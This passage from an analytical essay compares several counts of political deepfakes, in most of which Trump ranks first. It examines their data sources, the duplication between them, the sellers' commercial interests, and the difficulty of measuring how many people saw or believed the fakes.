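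Kapwing's *Deepfake Videos Have Gone Mainstream* correctly describes the 12,384 requests for videos of Trump as "prompts", but PetaPixel's *Study Reveals The Most Deepfaked People of 2024* (2024) reported them as videos "created". It added that a video of Trump is nearly 110 times more likely to be fake than one of Harris, who had 113 requests. That figure is only the ratio of the two request counts, and the likelihood that a video is fake also depends on how many genuine videos of the person exist. Someone who makes a request may also dislike the result, try again with different words, or never show the video to anyone.

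Kapwing's count of 113 for Harris is surprisingly low beside the 79 fakes of her in the Northwestern data. This may be because she became the Democratic candidate only in late July, and Kapwing had published its results by early October. People who play with a video tool may also choose different subjects from people who post political fakes. Kapwing had a product to promote, since the post with its results invites readers to try its free deepfake maker.

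Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, collected 82 audio and video fakes of public figures from July 2023 to July 2024. Its report, *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), covers 38 countries and sorts the people shown by office. Current and former heads of state or government were the largest group. The most common aims were fraud (26.8%) and attributing false statements to someone (25.6%). The Americans include Ocasio-Cortez, a victim of deepfake pornography. A count of named officials can rarely include sexual deepfakes, but it could include this one because she had described the experience to Rolling Stone.

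A much larger count comes from identifAI, an Italian startup that sells deepfake detection. Its April 2026 report covers more than 10,000 incidents since January 2020, and 46.9% of them concern the United States (Williams, 2026, *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*). The company looked for English-language news coverage or explicit mentions on social media, and used a language model to sort the results. Searching in English must have raised the American share.

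Nearly a third of identifAI's incidents date from March 2026. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* gives 3,165 for that month, compared with four for January 2020. The war with Iran had just begun and produced many fakes, but Surfshark found only 809 incidents worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. IdentifAI may be separately counting many posts that Surfshark would treat as one incident.

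Surfshark's *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) also counts election deepfakes, and reports 235 incidents in 46 countries since 2020, 87 of them in the United States. The United States had 34 incidents from January to September 2026, already more than the 28 in all of 2024. Those 28 are from the same election in which the Northwestern team found 231 fakes, so one of Surfshark's incidents may cover about eight fakes. Gibson calls the incidents "campaigns" at one point, which may be a better name.

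| Count | What is counted | Source of cases | Period | Duplicates | Trump's place | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | Incidents in the news | Resemble AI | March 2024 to early 2026 | Resemble AI merges them, with no published rule | First, 90 of 156 | Sister companies sell security products |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Fakes on social media | Purdue collection, fact-checkers, Google Alerts | May to December 2024 | Copies on several platforms count once | First, 111 of 231 | None apparent |
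| Kapwing | Requests to a video tool | Pika's Discord channel | 2024, before October | No rule given | First, 12,384 requests | Offers a deepfake maker |
| Recorded Future | Audio and video fakes of public figures | Its own researchers | July 2023 to July 2024 | No rule given | Not given | Sells threat intelligence |
| identifAI | Incidents in the news or on social media | English-language articles and posts | January 2020 to March 2026 | No rule given | Not given | Sells deepfake detection |
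| Surfshark, politicians | Incidents in the news | Resemble AI, AI Incident Database | 2017 to March 2025 | Combines two databases, with no rule given | First, 25 of 143 | Sells privacy software |
| Surfshark, elections | Election incidents in the news | Media reports | 2020 to September 2026 | No rule given | Not given | Sells privacy software |

### Which counts share their data

Trump is first in every count in the table that ranks him, but several of the counts use the same data. Cybernews and Surfshark, which are sister companies, both drew on Resemble AI's database. Surfshark used it again in November 2026, along with the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, to count 2,430 incidents worldwide. The two companies' agreement about Trump is therefore based largely on the same entries.

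The Northwestern team and Surfshark both took cases from the AI Incident Database. *Spitting Images*, the German Marshall Fund's tracker of election deepfakes, also uses the database, along with Google news alerts. The Northwestern count and the study that classified 70 fakes as realistic or unrealistic both drew on the Purdue collection, so they partly describe the same pictures.

Researchers who don't use these databases may still depend on the same newspapers. For its earlier study *Global map* (2025), Surfshark searched media reports country by country and used only the latest affected election in each. BrokerChooser's celebrity ranking probably also relies on news reports. If editors prefer stories about Trump, all of these counts will be biased towards him.

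Kapwing's count doesn't have this problem, because people type requests whether or not a journalist is interested. The discount-code site NetVoucherCodes did a similar count for Midjourney, an AI image generator, over roughly two years up to April 2024. PetaPixel's *Donald Trump Is the Most Popular Subject for AI Images* (2024) reports that Midjourney users typed Trump's name 241,975 times, the actress Ana de Armas's 127,081 times and Biden's 98,953 times.

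These two counts are the best evidence that Trump's first place isn't just a product of press coverage. But both are from before 2025, so they don't cover what people asked for in his second term. The American Sunlight Project didn't rely on the press either. It searched pornography sites, but it covered only one kind of fake and withheld the names.

### How many fakes, how many viewers, how many believers

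None of these counts measures how many fakes are in circulation. Surfshark repeats a British government forecast that about eight million deepfakes would be shared worldwide in 2025. If the forecast was roughly right, there were about 5,000 shared deepfakes for each of the 1,567 incidents in Resemble AI's annual report.

A better estimate would start with a sample of all posts, including those nobody has complained about. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) examined images from X, Bluesky and Reddit and found that 5.86% of the election-related images were deepfakes. Most of the deepfakes were harmless, and the harmful ones got little attention. Researchers could sample posts about American officials in the same way and record whose face appears in each deepfake.

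The sorting would have to be very accurate. If a detector flagged only 5.86% of all images, but wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones, about half of the flagged images would be genuine. Such a sample would also miss private messages like those from the Rubio impostor.

The number of people who saw the fakes is just as hard to find. View counts record how often a platform displayed a post, so one person can add several views, and bots can add many more. The Northwestern team took engagement figures only from the platform where a fake was still accessible, so views of copies elsewhere are missing. Platforms have better data, but CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, complains in *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* that most haven't published a full account of how deepfakes spread. It wants them to release figures on reach and on who was exposed.

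Surveys don't solve the problem, because someone who took a fake for a genuine video would say they hadn't seen a deepfake. A survey therefore mostly measures the fakes that people recognized. Cooke (2026) reports that in a British survey by the think tank Demos, 39% were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake, and more people doubted that they could identify one (43%) than felt confident that they could (38%).

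The counts also don't measure how many people believed what they saw. The Northwestern team came closest by collecting 5,577 comments on the fakes and using a small language model to sort them by political side. The model labelled only 29 as anti-Democrat, but when the researchers grouped the same comments by topic, one group had 134 comments that were overwhelmingly hostile to Harris, so the labels are unreliable. Even accurate labels wouldn't show belief, since people can enjoy an attack on a politician they dislike while knowing that it's fake. In another group of 64 comments, many users called the video a deepfake or warned others about it, but people who were fooled had no reason to mention deepfakes.

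Recorded Future cites a survey in which 72.7% of respondents correctly identified deepfakes of someone familiar, but only 43.9% did so for someone unfamiliar. The company goes too far when it infers that fakes of well-known leaders are unlikely to convince anyone. More than a quarter of respondents missed the familiar fakes, and people scrolling through a feed are probably less alert than people answering a survey. But if familiarity helps people spot fakes, a fake of Trump may fool a smaller share of its viewers than an equally good fake of a little-known representative.
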